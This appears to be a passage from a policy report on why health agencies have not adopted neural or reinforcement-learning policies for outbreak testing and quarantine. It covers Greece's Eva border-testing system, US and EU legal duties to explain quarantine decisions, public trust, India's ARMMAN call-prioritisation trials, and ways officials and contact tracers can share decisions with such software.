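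Privacy limits the data further. The Eva team consulted lawyers, epidemiologists and officials about what the form could ask. They left out occupation, which might have helped predict infection, because they considered the question too invasive. If a cluster policy needed to know where people worked or whom they lived with, an agency might reject it for that reason alone.

### Staff, laboratories and contracts

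The algorithm was a small part of what Greece had to organise. Bastani and colleagues report that Eva depended on 120 teams of doctors and nurses, 200 firefighters and police officers, 32 laboratories, and drivers who took samples from the islands twice a day. They advise anyone planning a similar system to prioritise solving such operational problems, because RL works well only if reliable results come back quickly. A local health department that waits five days for test results would gain little from a policy that updates its decisions every morning.

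The designers' papers also record several things Greek officials asked for or refused. These anecdotes show what concerned one government, but not which concerns mattered most. Officials wanted each point of entry to use one type of swab and one laboratory where possible, to prevent mix-ups and backlogs. They also allowed laboratories to pool samples from five travellers, but no more, because they worried about accuracy.

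The limit on pooling meant that laboratories needed more tests. A laboratory tests the pooled sample once and tests people separately only if it is positive. When two travellers in 1,000 are infected, testing 1,000 people takes about 210 tests in pools of five and about 120 in pools of ten. Officials were therefore willing to give up considerable capacity to be more confident in each result. Pools of five also helped more than the algorithm did, since they let each test cover almost five people, while Eva found 1.85 times as many cases as random testing.

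Contracts fixed the laboratory arrangements, and the government considered it too expensive and risky to change them in the middle of the summer, so it had to get them right before the first tourist arrived. Software is easier to change, but each change may need approval. Eva's designers kept its parts separate so that they could change one without changing the others. For example, they could have defined new types for vaccinated travellers without changing the rule that allocated tests. They argue that officials accept small adjustments to an existing system more readily than a new approach.

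Peng and Perrault's system also has separate parts, but they are harder to change one at a time. If an agency retrained the infection estimator for a new variant, the scoring network would receive different probabilities and might rank people differently, so a cautious agency would have to test the whole system again.

### Liability and politics

Bolshov and Chumachenko found few mechanisms in the 13 studies for holding anyone accountable for an automated decision. If a policy recommends no test for a contact who then infects nursing home residents, the health department, the software supplier and the researchers who built the simulator could blame one another. Responsibility was clearer in Greece, where the General Secretariat of Public Health set the test budgets and the prime minister's office approved the grey list.

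Opacity probably matters more for liability than for staffing or data. A contact tracer who makes a mistake can explain what they knew at the time, but an official who relied on a neural network may be unable to give an inquiry a similar explanation. The person affected may also have a legal right to reasons for the decision. But neither review reports a case in which fear of liability stopped a deployment, so its effect on adoption, like that of opacity, has not been measured.

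Politics can favour secrecy as well as openness, so a system that officials can read may remain fairly opaque to the public. The Greek government's dashboards showed officials the estimated risk for each type of traveller, but the published versions hide which type is which. The designers' articles also give the number of infections only as a proportion of Eva's total, and leave some points of entry off the map because the information was sensitive.

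### How the barriers compare

The lack of live testing explains why health agencies don't use neural outbreak policies better than opacity does. An agency has little reason to ask how a network chooses people until it has some evidence that the choices are good, and for these policies that evidence still comes from simulators. The data problem is the best-documented barrier, because the Eva team measured how badly published figures performed. Staffing and contracts clearly shaped Eva, but Greece overcame problems with both in a few months, under unusual pressure.

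Opacity may become the main barrier later. If a cluster policy did well in a live trial, an agency would have to decide whether to let it influence who stays at home, and then defend individual decisions in public. Eva's designers expected this and prepared for it from the beginning. Researchers who wait until after a successful trial to prepare may find that they can't explain the network they tested.

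How health departments themselves would rank these concerns is a separate matter, and neither review asked them. A survey would have to be designed with care. Almost any official will agree that explainability is important if the question costs nothing to answer. It would be more informative to offer a choice between two systems:

- a neural network that reduced infections in a neighbouring county's trial, but can't give reasons for individual decisions
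- a one-page rule that has done well only in a simulator

Researchers could vary the results, price, staff time and liability for mistakes in their survey questions to work out how much of each a department would give up for a readable policy. They should ask tracers as well as directors, since a director may never have to explain a decision over the phone.

The survey should also ask whether a department has ever considered such a policy and, if it rejected one, what reasons it recorded at the time. Procurement files and meeting minutes would be better evidence than memory. If a department rejected a system because it couldn't be connected to the case records, staff might later remember the reason as a lack of trust.

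## What are the people tested and quarantined owed, and what do they trust?

Suppose a health officer tells the man with an infection probability of 0.15 to stay at home, and he asks why. What the officer owes him depends on where he lives and whether he was given an order or only advice. In Europe, it also depends on how much a human contributed to the decision.

### What a US quarantine order has to explain

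The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements relating to the issuance of a Federal order for quarantine* (2017) lists what a federal order must contain. The director of the CDC, or a delegate, has to sign it, and it must give:

- the person's identity and the place of quarantine
- the facts behind the director's reasonable belief that the person is in an infectious or pre-infectious stage of the disease
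- the facts behind the belief that the person is about to cross a state line, or could infect others who may do so
- the time limit for reassessing the order, and the right to a medical review
- the criminal penalties for disobeying
- the conditions for any medical examination, including informed consent

These rules cover only federal orders. State and local health departments act under their own laws, and a tracer who only advises someone to stay at home has not issued an order. Still, the federal rules are a clear standard for testing an explanation.

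The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interstate Quarantine* (2000) defines a reasonable belief that someone is infected as one based on "specific articulable facts" from which a health officer could infer that the person was exposed and may be carrying the disease. The definition sets no minimum probability, so a probability of 0.15 is not automatically too low.

"The model ranked you highly" would almost certainly fail this test because it contains no fact about exposure. It would also mislead the man, since a high rank for testing does not mean a high risk of infection. "Your estimated infection probability was 0.15" would probably fail too, because the order has to give the facts behind that conclusion. An order would probably pass if it stated that he worked beside a colleague on Monday, that she tested positive on Wednesday and that two others in the office have since fallen ill. Including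 the probability would make that order only slightly more likely to pass.

This duty has a gap. Under the federal definitions, the pre-infectious stage starts at a person's first opportunity for exposure, and it includes people who never become infectious. If the disease is serious enough to cause a public health emergency, the whole cluster therefore qualifies, and every colleague in the office could receive an order with the same facts. The order has to explain why the man may be infected, but it can lawfully leave out why the network distinguished him from a colleague with a probability of 0.05, who goes free.

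### Review within days

A person under a federal quarantine order gets a first review without having to ask for it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory reassessment of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* (2017) requires someone other than the official who issued the order to reassess it within 72 hours. The reviewer examines the records behind the order and decides whether a less restrictive measure would adequately protect the public.

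A test would be a less restrictive measure for this man, since a negative result would release him. If he is still at home because he ranked forty-eighth on a day with 40 tests, reassessing only the quarantine rule would miss the reason he is still confined. The agency would have to explain why testing other people was worth more than testing him.

If the order continues, a quarantined person can request a medical review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical review of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* gives them the right to see the records about them and to have a lawyer, relative or doctor submit evidence. People on low incomes can get representatives at public expense. The reviewer is a clinician qualified in infectious diseases, who may work for the CDC but cannot be the official who issued the order. The reviewer writes a report on whether the order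 should stand and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

Such a reviewer could judge whether a day in a shared office is a serious exposure, but could not check the estimate of 0.15 by inspecting the network. The estimate might also have changed by the time of the review, because the policy produces a new one every day, the man may have to wait three days to request a review, and the rules set no fixed deadline for holding it. The agency would need to keep the inputs and the version of the network from the day of the order. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative records relating to Federal quarantine, isolation, or conditional release*, the official record includes any epidemiological information the agency considered. That presumably covers a model's estimate if an official relied on it, although the rule does not mention models.

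### What European data-protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a quarantine order clearly does. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the decision and protect the person's rights. A health agency would probably need such a law. Because the policy uses health data, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest unless the person had explicitly consented.

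A policy's recommendation may count as an automated decision even if a tracer makes the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court about the credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or another company "draws strongly" on it. The ruling concerned contracts, so applying it to tracers is an inference. But if tracers followed a policy's recommendation for 990 of 1,000 contacts, the agency would struggle to argue that they did not draw strongly on it.

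In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people can demand when an automated assessment is used to make a decision about them. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, contradicting the assessment.

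The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse its operator from explaining it. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

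"The model ranked you highly" also fails, since it does not tell the man which of his data counted. "Your estimated infection probability was 0.15, based on these facts" is much better, but only if the facts are the right ones. The US rule requires facts that support a belief about infection, while the European rule requires the facts and principles the system used. Peng and Perrault's scoring network does not receive the number of hours the man spent beside his colleague, so a tracer who cites those hours gives a good reason for quarantine but an inaccurate account of the estimate. Fidelity is therefore a legal matter in Europe, because a post-hoc explanation that matches the network poorly does not describe the procedure that was applied.

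A notice along these lines would probably meet the main demands of both systems:

> You and a colleague were both at work on Monday, and she tested positive on Wednesday. You have no symptoms and have not taken a test. Based on this and on the symptoms and test results in your group, a computer model estimates a 15 percent chance that you are infectious today. We order people to stay at home when that chance is above 9 percent. A negative test would lower your estimate to about 5 percent, and you could go out.

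The last sentence is probably the most useful to him, because he learns from it what would end the quarantine. He could also point out that he was on leave on Monday, and he has rights under the GDPR to check and correct his data.

However, European courts are too slow to release anyone from a ten-day quarantine. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the credit company had broken the law, but the Court of Justice did not settle what the company owed the woman until February 2025. The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their position on amendments in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come.

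### The AI Act and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to explanation, which applies even when a person makes the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). Someone subject to a significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

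Whether a testing or quarantine policy is high-risk depends on a fixed list of uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare, and systems that assess the health risk posed by people entering a member state. It does not mention quarantine within a country.

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that shares out limited hours of home care as high-risk because it affects access to an essential service. They do not classify a system that only identifies people who need preventive care as high-risk, unless someone uses its output to set priorities. A system that ranks people for scarce tests sets priorities, so it would probably count as high-risk.

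A separate system that only recommended quarantine might not be on the high-risk list. The man could then have a right under the AI Act to learn why he wasn't tested, but not why he had to stay at home. Putting both functions in one program might close that gap, because the Commission assesses connected parts as a whole and Article 86 covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output. An agency could not avoid the classification by having a tracer approve each decision, because under the draft guidelines human involvement is disregarded in determining a system's purpose.

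For border checks, the draft distinguishes between assessing individuals and assessing groups. Flagging one traveller as an infection risk from biometric readings and travel history is high-risk, and so is choosing individuals on a flight by their own features. Testing everyone on a flight because of where it came from is not high-risk. Greece's Eva selected only some travellers from a given place for testing, so it would be hard to classify from these examples.

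Even for a high-risk system, it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* generally applies the Act from 2 August 2026 but postpones the rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed sections include the rule that defines a high-risk system but not Article 86, so in late 2026 people may have a right to explanations from a category of system that does not legally exist yet. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the general start date.

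### Do people accept medical advice from an algorithm?

An agency can meet all these duties and still fail to persuade people. The most relevant experiments on public attitudes concern medical advice that people were free to refuse, and were done before the current generation of AI systems.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered about 200 business students a free assessment of their stress. Forty percent signed up when a doctor was to make the diagnosis and 26 percent when a computer was, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. In further experiments, this resistance disappeared when the algorithm only supported a doctor who made the decision. One cause was people's belief that an algorithm would overlook what was unusual about them. That belief would be partly correct about Peng and Perrault's network, which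 has no input for the woman's elderly father.

Explanation also helped in a later set of studies. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five experiments with 2,699 participants. People thought they understood doctors' decisions better than an algorithm's, but much of their confidence about doctors was illusory and faded when they tried to explain how a doctor decides. A short account of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. The effect also appeared in a field test of online advertisements for a skin-cancer app, with 14,013 observations.

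These results suggest that equal accuracy is not enough to win acceptance, and that human involvement and a brief explanation can each increase it. They don't show which matters most, because no experiment varied accuracy, human involvement and explanation together. No participant had to decide whether a particular piece of advice was wrong.

Above all, signing up for a free test is very different from obeying a quarantine order that means losing a week's wages. A health agency could study responses to quarantine orders directly, since it has to notify contacts anyway. It could randomly assign contacts to receive a notice with only the instruction, one with reasons, or one with reasons and the name of a person who reviewed the case, and compare how many in each group took their test and how many reported staying at home.

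### Restrictions that came without reasons

Two pandemic systems used software to restrict people with little explanation. Neither was an RL policy, so they are evidence about how the public reacts to opaque restrictions, but not about neural networks.

China's health code system gave each person a green, yellow or red code on their phone, and people needed a green one to enter shops, stations and other public places. *In Coronavirus Fight, China Gives Citizens a Color Code, With Red Flags* (Mozur, Zhong and Krolik, *New York Times*, 2020) reported that neither the authorities nor the company involved had explained in detail how the system classified people. Some of those told to isolate were frightened and had no idea what they had done.

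In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province found that their health codes had turned red. The banks had frozen their savings, and many of the customers were planning to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. City investigators later found that officials had given 1,317 customers red codes without a health reason. The case caused widespread anger, and the city punished five officials.

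People were angry about the abuse of power, not about an algorithm that was hard to understand. But the lack of reasons helped the officials misuse the red codes, because a code given for a planned protest looked the same as one given for an infection. The customers worked out what had happened by comparing notes and noticing what they had in common. If each order had to state a specific exposure, the officials would have had to invent one for each person, who could then have disputed it. Making this kind of misuse harder is a stronger argument for giving reasons than any gain in reported trust. People also used the codes because they could not enter a station without one, so obedience is poor evidence of trust.

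Britain's NHS COVID-19 app was voluntary. It estimated risk from the distance and duration of contact between phones, and told users whose risk exceeded a threshold to isolate. To protect privacy, it did not tell them whom they had met or where. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the app prevented between about 284,000 and 594,000 cases in its first three months, depending on the method. The app could have had an effect only if enough people acted on alerts that gave them almost no explanation.

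In one week of July 2021, the app sent more than 600,000 alerts in England and Wales, and newspapers reported staff shortages and users who had deleted it. In August, to reduce alerts, the government made the app check fewer days of past contact when the infected person had no symptoms. The app had been no easier to understand in the winter, so users probably lost patience more because it kept so many people at home than because it was opaque.

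### When people stop obeying

Peng and Perrault's simulator assumes that everyone told to stay at home does so. But in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, which drew on 37 surveys with almost 75,000 responses, Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021) found that only about 43 percent of people with symptoms reported isolating fully. Adherence was lower among people in financial hardship, those with a dependent child and those in key jobs, so sick pay may increase compliance more than a better explanation would.

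The best threshold can change when the rule itself affects how many people obey, though it would stay the same if compliance fell equally under every rule.

In this invented example, 80 contacts have an infection probability of 10 percent and 20 have one of 60 percent, so on average 20 of the 100 are infectious. A needless day in quarantine carries a penalty of 0.1, as in Peng and Perrault's main experiments, and nobody takes a test. A strict rule quarantines everyone above 9 percent, which means all 100. A selective rule quarantines only the 20 at high risk. The table gives each rule's expected penalty for one day, so lower is better.

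| Rule | Everyone obeys | Obedience depends on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8.0 | 14.0 (half obey) |
| Selective | 8.8 | 9.9 (nine in ten obey) |

If everyone obeys, the strict rule does slightly better. It keeps all the infectious people at home but causes 80 needless days of quarantine. If half the contacts ignore it because they can see that most people in quarantine are healthy, ten infectious people go out. The selective rule then does much better, even though it exempts eight of the infectious people from quarantine. If nine in ten people obey the selective rule, the strict rule needs about 84 percent obedience to do better.

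A policy trained as if everyone obeys would learn the strict rule and score well for it. The obedience rates in the table are assumptions, and researchers would have to measure whether people obey selective rules more often than strict ones.

People can also withdraw before the policy makes any decision about them. An infected person who expects all their friends to lose a week's pay may not name them. Those friends never enter a cluster, and a score calculated per contact leaves them out, so the policy's results could look steady while the outbreak grew. To represent this, designers would need a simulator in which people become less likely to name contacts, report symptoms and stay at home as needless quarantine days accumulate.

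### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Officials may reasonably object that a published rule teaches people how to evade it, because the policy depends on symptoms that people report themselves. In the earlier example, reporting a cough raised the woman's estimate from 11 to 71 percent. If she hides the cough, the estimate drops to about 9.1 percent, almost exactly the quarantine threshold, so a single lie could let her avoid quarantine.

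But she could think of that lie without seeing the rule, since people know that a cough counts against them during an outbreak. Other inputs, such as laboratory results, are much harder to fake. Exaggerating to get a test could also backfire, because a contact who invents a cough may move so far above the quarantine line that they have to stay at home without a test.

The law does not require disclosure of the details that would help someone determined to cheat. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that disclosing the full algorithm is neither required nor sufficient, and the right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, who receives one on request. An agency could publish the threshold and the kinds of facts that count while keeping the network's weights private. It could also reduce the motive to lie by paying people for days in quarantine and offering an early test.

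Privacy is a harder objection because the man's estimate depends partly on his colleagues' symptoms and results. In the credit case, which involved a similar conflict, the judges ruled that if an explanation contains other people's data, the organisation must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. That body then decides case by case how much to disclose. The judges also ruled that a country cannot have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In quarantine cases, though, the decision on disclosure would usually come after the man was free.

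An agency therefore needs wording it can use on the same day without revealing who tested positive. "Ten people elsewhere had a higher priority for today's tests" identifies nobody. "Someone in your group tested positive" doesn't identify the person in an office of 30, but the smallest clusters in Peng and Perrault's simulator have two contacts, and each would learn the other's test result from that sentence.

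## How can people and the policy share the decision?

How far a person shaped a decision matters under European law, and a health agency can involve people at several points. Officials can set the policy's goal before training, or choose from a menu of finished plans. Contact tracers can approve or override each recommendation, or handle only the cases that the software passes to them. In a large programme in India, software picks whom health workers phone, and the workers decide only what to say.

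### Health workers who follow the list

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them and to fix problems such as inconvenient call times, but they can reach only about 2 percent of the women each week, according to Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*.

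ARMMAN and researchers from Google and Harvard used a restless multi-armed bandit to choose whom to call. In a restless bandit, unlike an ordinary one, the options change even when nobody picks them. Here, women start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls. The program treats each woman as either listening or not listening, and uses past records to estimate her chance of listening next week with and without a call. The reward is the number of women who listen. The program calculates whom to call from these estimates, whereas the outbreak policies learn by trial and error.

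Suppose two women have stopped listening. The first has a 10 percent chance of listening next week without a call and a 40 percent chance with one. The second has a 60 percent chance without a call and a 70 percent chance with one. Over that week, a call adds 30 percentage points for the first woman and 10 for the second, so the first gets it, although the second would be more likely to listen after a call.

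The program uses a number called the Whittle index to account for later weeks too. A woman's index is the lowest subsidy the planner would have to receive for leaving her alone to make that choice as good as calling her. Workers call the women with the highest indices.

Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Learn to Intervene*, rank women by the Q-value of calling minus the Q-value of not calling, the same subtraction that gives the marginal test value. They prove that calling the women at the top of this list gives the highest total value for a fixed number of calls, because replacing any of them with someone lower down would reduce the total. The proof assumes that each woman's listening is independent of the others'. It does not carry over to outbreak testing, because one contact's test result changes the estimates for the rest of the cluster.

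### What the field trials measured

In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups and followed them for seven weeks. All the women received the recorded messages and could request a call themselves.

| How ARMMAN chose whom to call | Calls a week | Drops in listening prevented | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
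| No calls from ARMMAN | 0 | | |
| Order of enrolment | 225 | 101 | 5.2% |
| Restless bandit | 225 | 622 | 32.0% |

A woman who stopped listening for three weeks counts as three drops, so the bandit kept fewer than 622 women listening. Its advantage over making no calls is probably not due to chance (p = 0.044), but its advantage over calling women in the order they enrolled is less certain (p = 0.098).

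The trial also did not test the obvious, readable rule of calling women who have stopped listening. In the first week, all the bandit's calls went to women who were not listening, compared with 64 percent of the calls made in order of enrolment. Nobody knows how much of the bandit's lead this rule would have achieved.

The callers did not know which group a woman belonged to. Their trust in the program therefore can't explain the result.

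*Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes what workers saw once the system, SAHELI, was in regular use. An app randomly divided the week's list among them, based on how many hours each had available. It showed each woman's name and the number of attempted calls to her, and workers could open a record of past calls. The description mentions no priority score and no reason for a woman's selection. Workers called everyone on the list, trying each woman up to three times.

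ARMMAN's staff had more influence over the goal. *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023) studies what appears to be the same programme under changed names. The organisation itself decided that a woman counts as listening if she hears at least 30 seconds of one message in a week. Its staff also helped decide how often workers could call the same woman. They had compared calls with text messages and chosen calls because these had the greatest effect, although they were the most expensive option.

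The programme shows that health workers can use a ranked list for years without being told the reasons for the ranking. But a mistaken quarantine order can cost someone a week's wages, which is much more serious than the few minutes wasted by a mistaken phone call. The workers also had no recommendations to judge, so the programme provides no evidence on whether they could have spotted bad ones.

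*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAHELI ran from April 2022 until summer 2025 and served more than 350,000 mothers. It also describes a trial with 9,000 women in three equal groups, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks. In one of these groups, a model trained to predict listening as accurately as possible chose whom to call, and there were 10 percent fewer drops than in the group without calls. In the other, the model was trained directly to choose calls that would keep women listening, and there were 31 percent fewer drops than in the group without calls.

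That improvement may make the system harder to explain. A model trained to choose good calls can make less accurate predictions, which Verma and colleagues consider an acceptable trade-off. If an app told a worker that a call would raise a woman's chance of listening from 10 to 40 percent, those figures might be wrong even though calling her was a good choice.

The evidence that the calls improved health is weaker. In a later study, interviewers who did not know which women had received calls completed 1,554 interviews about three months after the expected delivery date. About 31 percent of the women selected for calls were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24 percent of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). The difference for iron pills was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.098). The interviewers asked about many health topics, but the published table covers only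 three questions, so even the calcium result needs confirmation.

### Stating a priority in words

SAHELI gave every woman's listening the same weight. An official who wanted to favour older mothers, for example, would have needed a programmer to rewrite the reward. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, gave that job to a language model:

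1. The official writes the priority as a sentence.
2. The language model receives the sentence and a list of facts recorded about each woman, such as age, education and whose phone she uses. It writes two possible rewards as computer code.
3. RL trains a policy for each reward in a simulator.
4. The program reports how much of the listening under each policy came from each age, income or education group.
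5. The language model picks the reward whose results fit the sentence better, then uses it as an example for another attempt.

Behari and colleagues tested 16 priorities in a simulation based on records of 7,668 mothers. On their scale, choosing women at random scores 0, and a policy trained on a human-written reward scores 1. The old reward, which treats all women equally, averaged 0.57. The language model's rewards averaged 0.87 on the first attempt and 0.93 after revision.

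The rewards differ in some large ways that the averages don't show. For the priority on older mothers, the human-written reward gave a listening woman in the oldest group 21 times the weight of any other listening woman. One example of the language model's code gave her about 1.7 times the weight at first and 1.2 times after revision. All three rewards favour older women, so an official who checked only for that would approve any of them.

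Vague wording caused a different kind of error. One priority concerned "technically challenged" women, by which the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or family member's phone. The language model also included women who could not read and women who had asked for evening calls. The model was Gemini Pro, which newer models have surpassed, but even a much better model can't determine which meaning an official intends without a clarifying question.

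An official using this method needs to read the breakdown by group, including the groups that lose calls, but doesn't need to read the code. Checking the result takes longer than the minute needed to write the sentence, and it is the step a busy official is most likely to skip. Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts monitor the breakdown and intervene when it looks wrong. They tested the method only in simulation and only in English.

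Later research has concentrated on the language model. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) trains one to translate stated preferences into rewards, and notes that people can't judge a reward until they see the policy it produces. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses ARMMAN's data to test another training method on the same task. Neither paper addresses whether officials would notice if the model mistranslated their preferences.

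In an outbreak, an official might write "be more careful with nursing homes". A language model could respond by lowering α2, the penalty for a needless day of quarantine, from 0.1 to 0.05 for those clusters. The quarantine threshold would then drop from about 9 percent to about 5 percent. Before approving the change, the official should see the new threshold and how many more healthy people it would keep at home. For a simpler priority, such as saving tests, an official could use Peng and Perrault's adjustable network and change the penalty for testing directly.

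### Choosing from a menu

Officials who can't say in advance how many quarantine days they would accept to prevent an infection may find it easier to compare finished plans. A useful list leaves out any plan that another plan beats on at least one measure and matches on the rest. The remaining plans form the Pareto frontier, where switching plans to improve one measure means doing worse on another.

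Three rules from Peng and colleagues' simulator show how this works. The figures are averages per contact, with α2 and the cost of a test both set to 0.1.

| Rule | Infectious days outside quarantine | Needless quarantine days |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom rule | 1.41 | 0.2 |
| CDC guideline | 1.27 | 7.3 |
| Neural network | 0.46 | 4.2 |

The neural network beats the CDC guideline on both measures, so the guideline is not on the frontier. The symptom rule is still on the frontier because it has by far the fewest needless quarantine days. But the guideline uses at most one test per contact, while the network uses about 1.5. If the number of tests is counted as a third measure, the guideline is back on the frontier. Officials therefore need to know which measures the designers counted, because the plans they are shown depend on those measures.

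*Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a planning tool developed in consultation with an anonymous public health body. The tool sets the level of masking, vaccination, school closures and workplace closures each week for a year. Even with only three measures, each either on or off each week, there would be about 10⁴⁷ possible plans, too many for anyone to compare. The officials also disagreed about which levels to allow, so the tool lets each measure take any value between none and full.

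Its best plans were easy to describe. In one simulated epidemic, the plan was to require masks and vaccinate as many people as possible for almost 150 days, then relax both measures. It never closed schools or workplaces. Mai and colleagues leave the final choice to officials because the choice may depend on culture or politics.

The plan depends on prices that someone has to set. The tool counts $100,000 for each death, $173 for each day that a person is infectious, and $1.80 a day for each person affected by a closure. Mai and colleagues warn that a lower price for workplace closures could bring them back into the plan. To test a different price, an official has to run the training again. In the most complex setting, training took three hours with the faster algorithm and 18 with the slower one. With the faster algorithm, officials could compare a few sets of prices in a day, but not during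 a meeting.

### Combining experts' plans

Experts can also supply the plans for a menu. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) started from a competition in which 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 programs to recommend COVID-19 restrictions for 235 countries and regions. Some programs used simple decision rules, and others used epidemic models or machine learning.

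Meyerson and colleagues trained a neural network to copy each program, so all 169 had the same form. An evolutionary search then combined pairs of networks, made small random changes and kept the results with the best trade-offs between predicted cases and the strictness of the measures. After 100 rounds, the new plans beat about 75 percent of the frontier formed by the copies of the experts' programs. Some programs that had scored poorly on their own contributed a lot to the final plans.

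This distillation runs in the opposite direction from the printed decision trees, turning even a readable rule into a neural network. Meyerson and colleagues argue that users can still trust the results if the original programs were explainable, since the search records which programs each plan descends from. That record helps people credit experts and ask them questions. But it doesn't explain why a plan closes schools in the third week, and a mixture of two sensible rules may not be sensible.

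Meyerson and colleagues also calculated that officials would choose one of the new plans almost every time, assuming they fix how strict they want to be and then take the plan with the fewest predicted cases. No officials took part, and the team acknowledges that tests with real users are needed. An official might object to the measure of strictness, which gives every type of restriction equal weight, so one step towards closing schools counts as much as one step towards requiring masks.

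The Thai budget pilot has since shown that officials will work with a menu when they have weeks to decide. The main danger of a menu is an error that affects every option. The same model predicted the cases for all of Meyerson and colleagues' plans, so if it overestimated the effect of closing schools, it would do so across the menu, and comparing the plans would not reveal the mistake.

### Approving, overriding and one tracer's shift

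A tracer who reviews individual recommendations needs to know what a high rank means and what information the network had and lacked about the contact. Requiring the tracer's approval and allowing the tracer to override lead to different outcomes when time runs out. Suppose a tracer has 40 recommended tests to review before the laboratory's deadline and gets through 25. If each test needs approval, the other 15 people are not tested, whereas if tests go ahead unless the tracer objects, those 15 are tested without review. In a fast outbreak, letting unreviewed recommendations go ahead is probably better for testing, but it would be hard to defend for quarantine.

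Suppose the tracer does review all 40 recommendations, which takes two hours at three minutes each. She has worked in the district for years and overrides five of them. The second column of this invented log lists the network's estimate of each cancelled test's value.

| Place on the list | Marginal test value | Reason for the override |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | He was abroad on the day of the exposure |
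| 11 | 0.18 | She tested positive at a private clinic yesterday |
| 19 | 0.13 | He refuses to take a test |
| 26 | 0.10 | She coughs every spring because of hay fever |
| 38 | 0.06 | The woman in 52nd place looks after her elderly father and needs the test more |

The first four tests go to the next people on the list, and the fifth goes to the woman in 52nd place.

Each reason calls for a different response, so an agency that collected a hundred of them would know where to look first. The traveller's case points to a mistake in the exposure records, and the private test points to a missing link with the clinic. Retraining the network would fix neither problem. If refusals are common, the simulator's assumption that everyone cooperates is wrong. Many entries about hay fever would be a reason to check the simulator's 1 percent figure for symptoms in uninfected people. The case of the elderly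 father shows a gap in the goal, because the reward gives no credit for protecting a particular relative.

The network's own values are a poor way to judge the overrides, because they are least reliable when the tracer has information the network lacks. By those values, the five cancelled tests add up to 0.71 points, and the traveller's test accounts for a third of that. Yet his is the clearest case for an override, since he was never exposed.

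Test results would not settle the matter either. Suppose 4 of the 35 people she left on the list test positive, and 1 of the 5 she added. Her rate is 20 percent and the network's is 11 percent, but hers would be zero if that one positive had been negative. Many well-chosen tests also come back negative. Nobody knows what a test would have shown for the woman with hay fever, because she was not tested. For disagreements like that one, the agency could test both the person removed and the person added, which would take one extra test.

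The log contains even less information about the other 35 recommendations, because the record is the same whether the tracer agreed with them or barely looked at them. It also leaves out people far down the list whom she never considered. Some reasons are easy to check, such as a trip abroad, but a tracer who wanted to help a friend could invent one that is harder to check, such as an elderly father.

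An agency should be careful about training the network on contact tracers' overrides, because the network would learn to copy their favouritism and mistakes along with their local knowledge.

### Handing over the difficult cases

Contact tracers could save time if the program made the easy decisions and passed the rest to them. If it passed on 30 of 420 contacts and each took ten minutes, the tracers' work would take five hours. Spending three minutes on every contact would take 21 hours.

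The difficulty is deciding which cases to hand over to people. Decisions about contacts close to the quarantine threshold, for example those with an infection probability between 5 and 15 percent, matter least by the policy's own score, even though they are the obvious ones to hand over.

This rule would also miss the network's most confident mistakes, because the tracer would spend her five hours on borderline cases. If a wrong exposure date gave the traveller an estimate of 60 percent, the program would keep him at home without sending his case to her.

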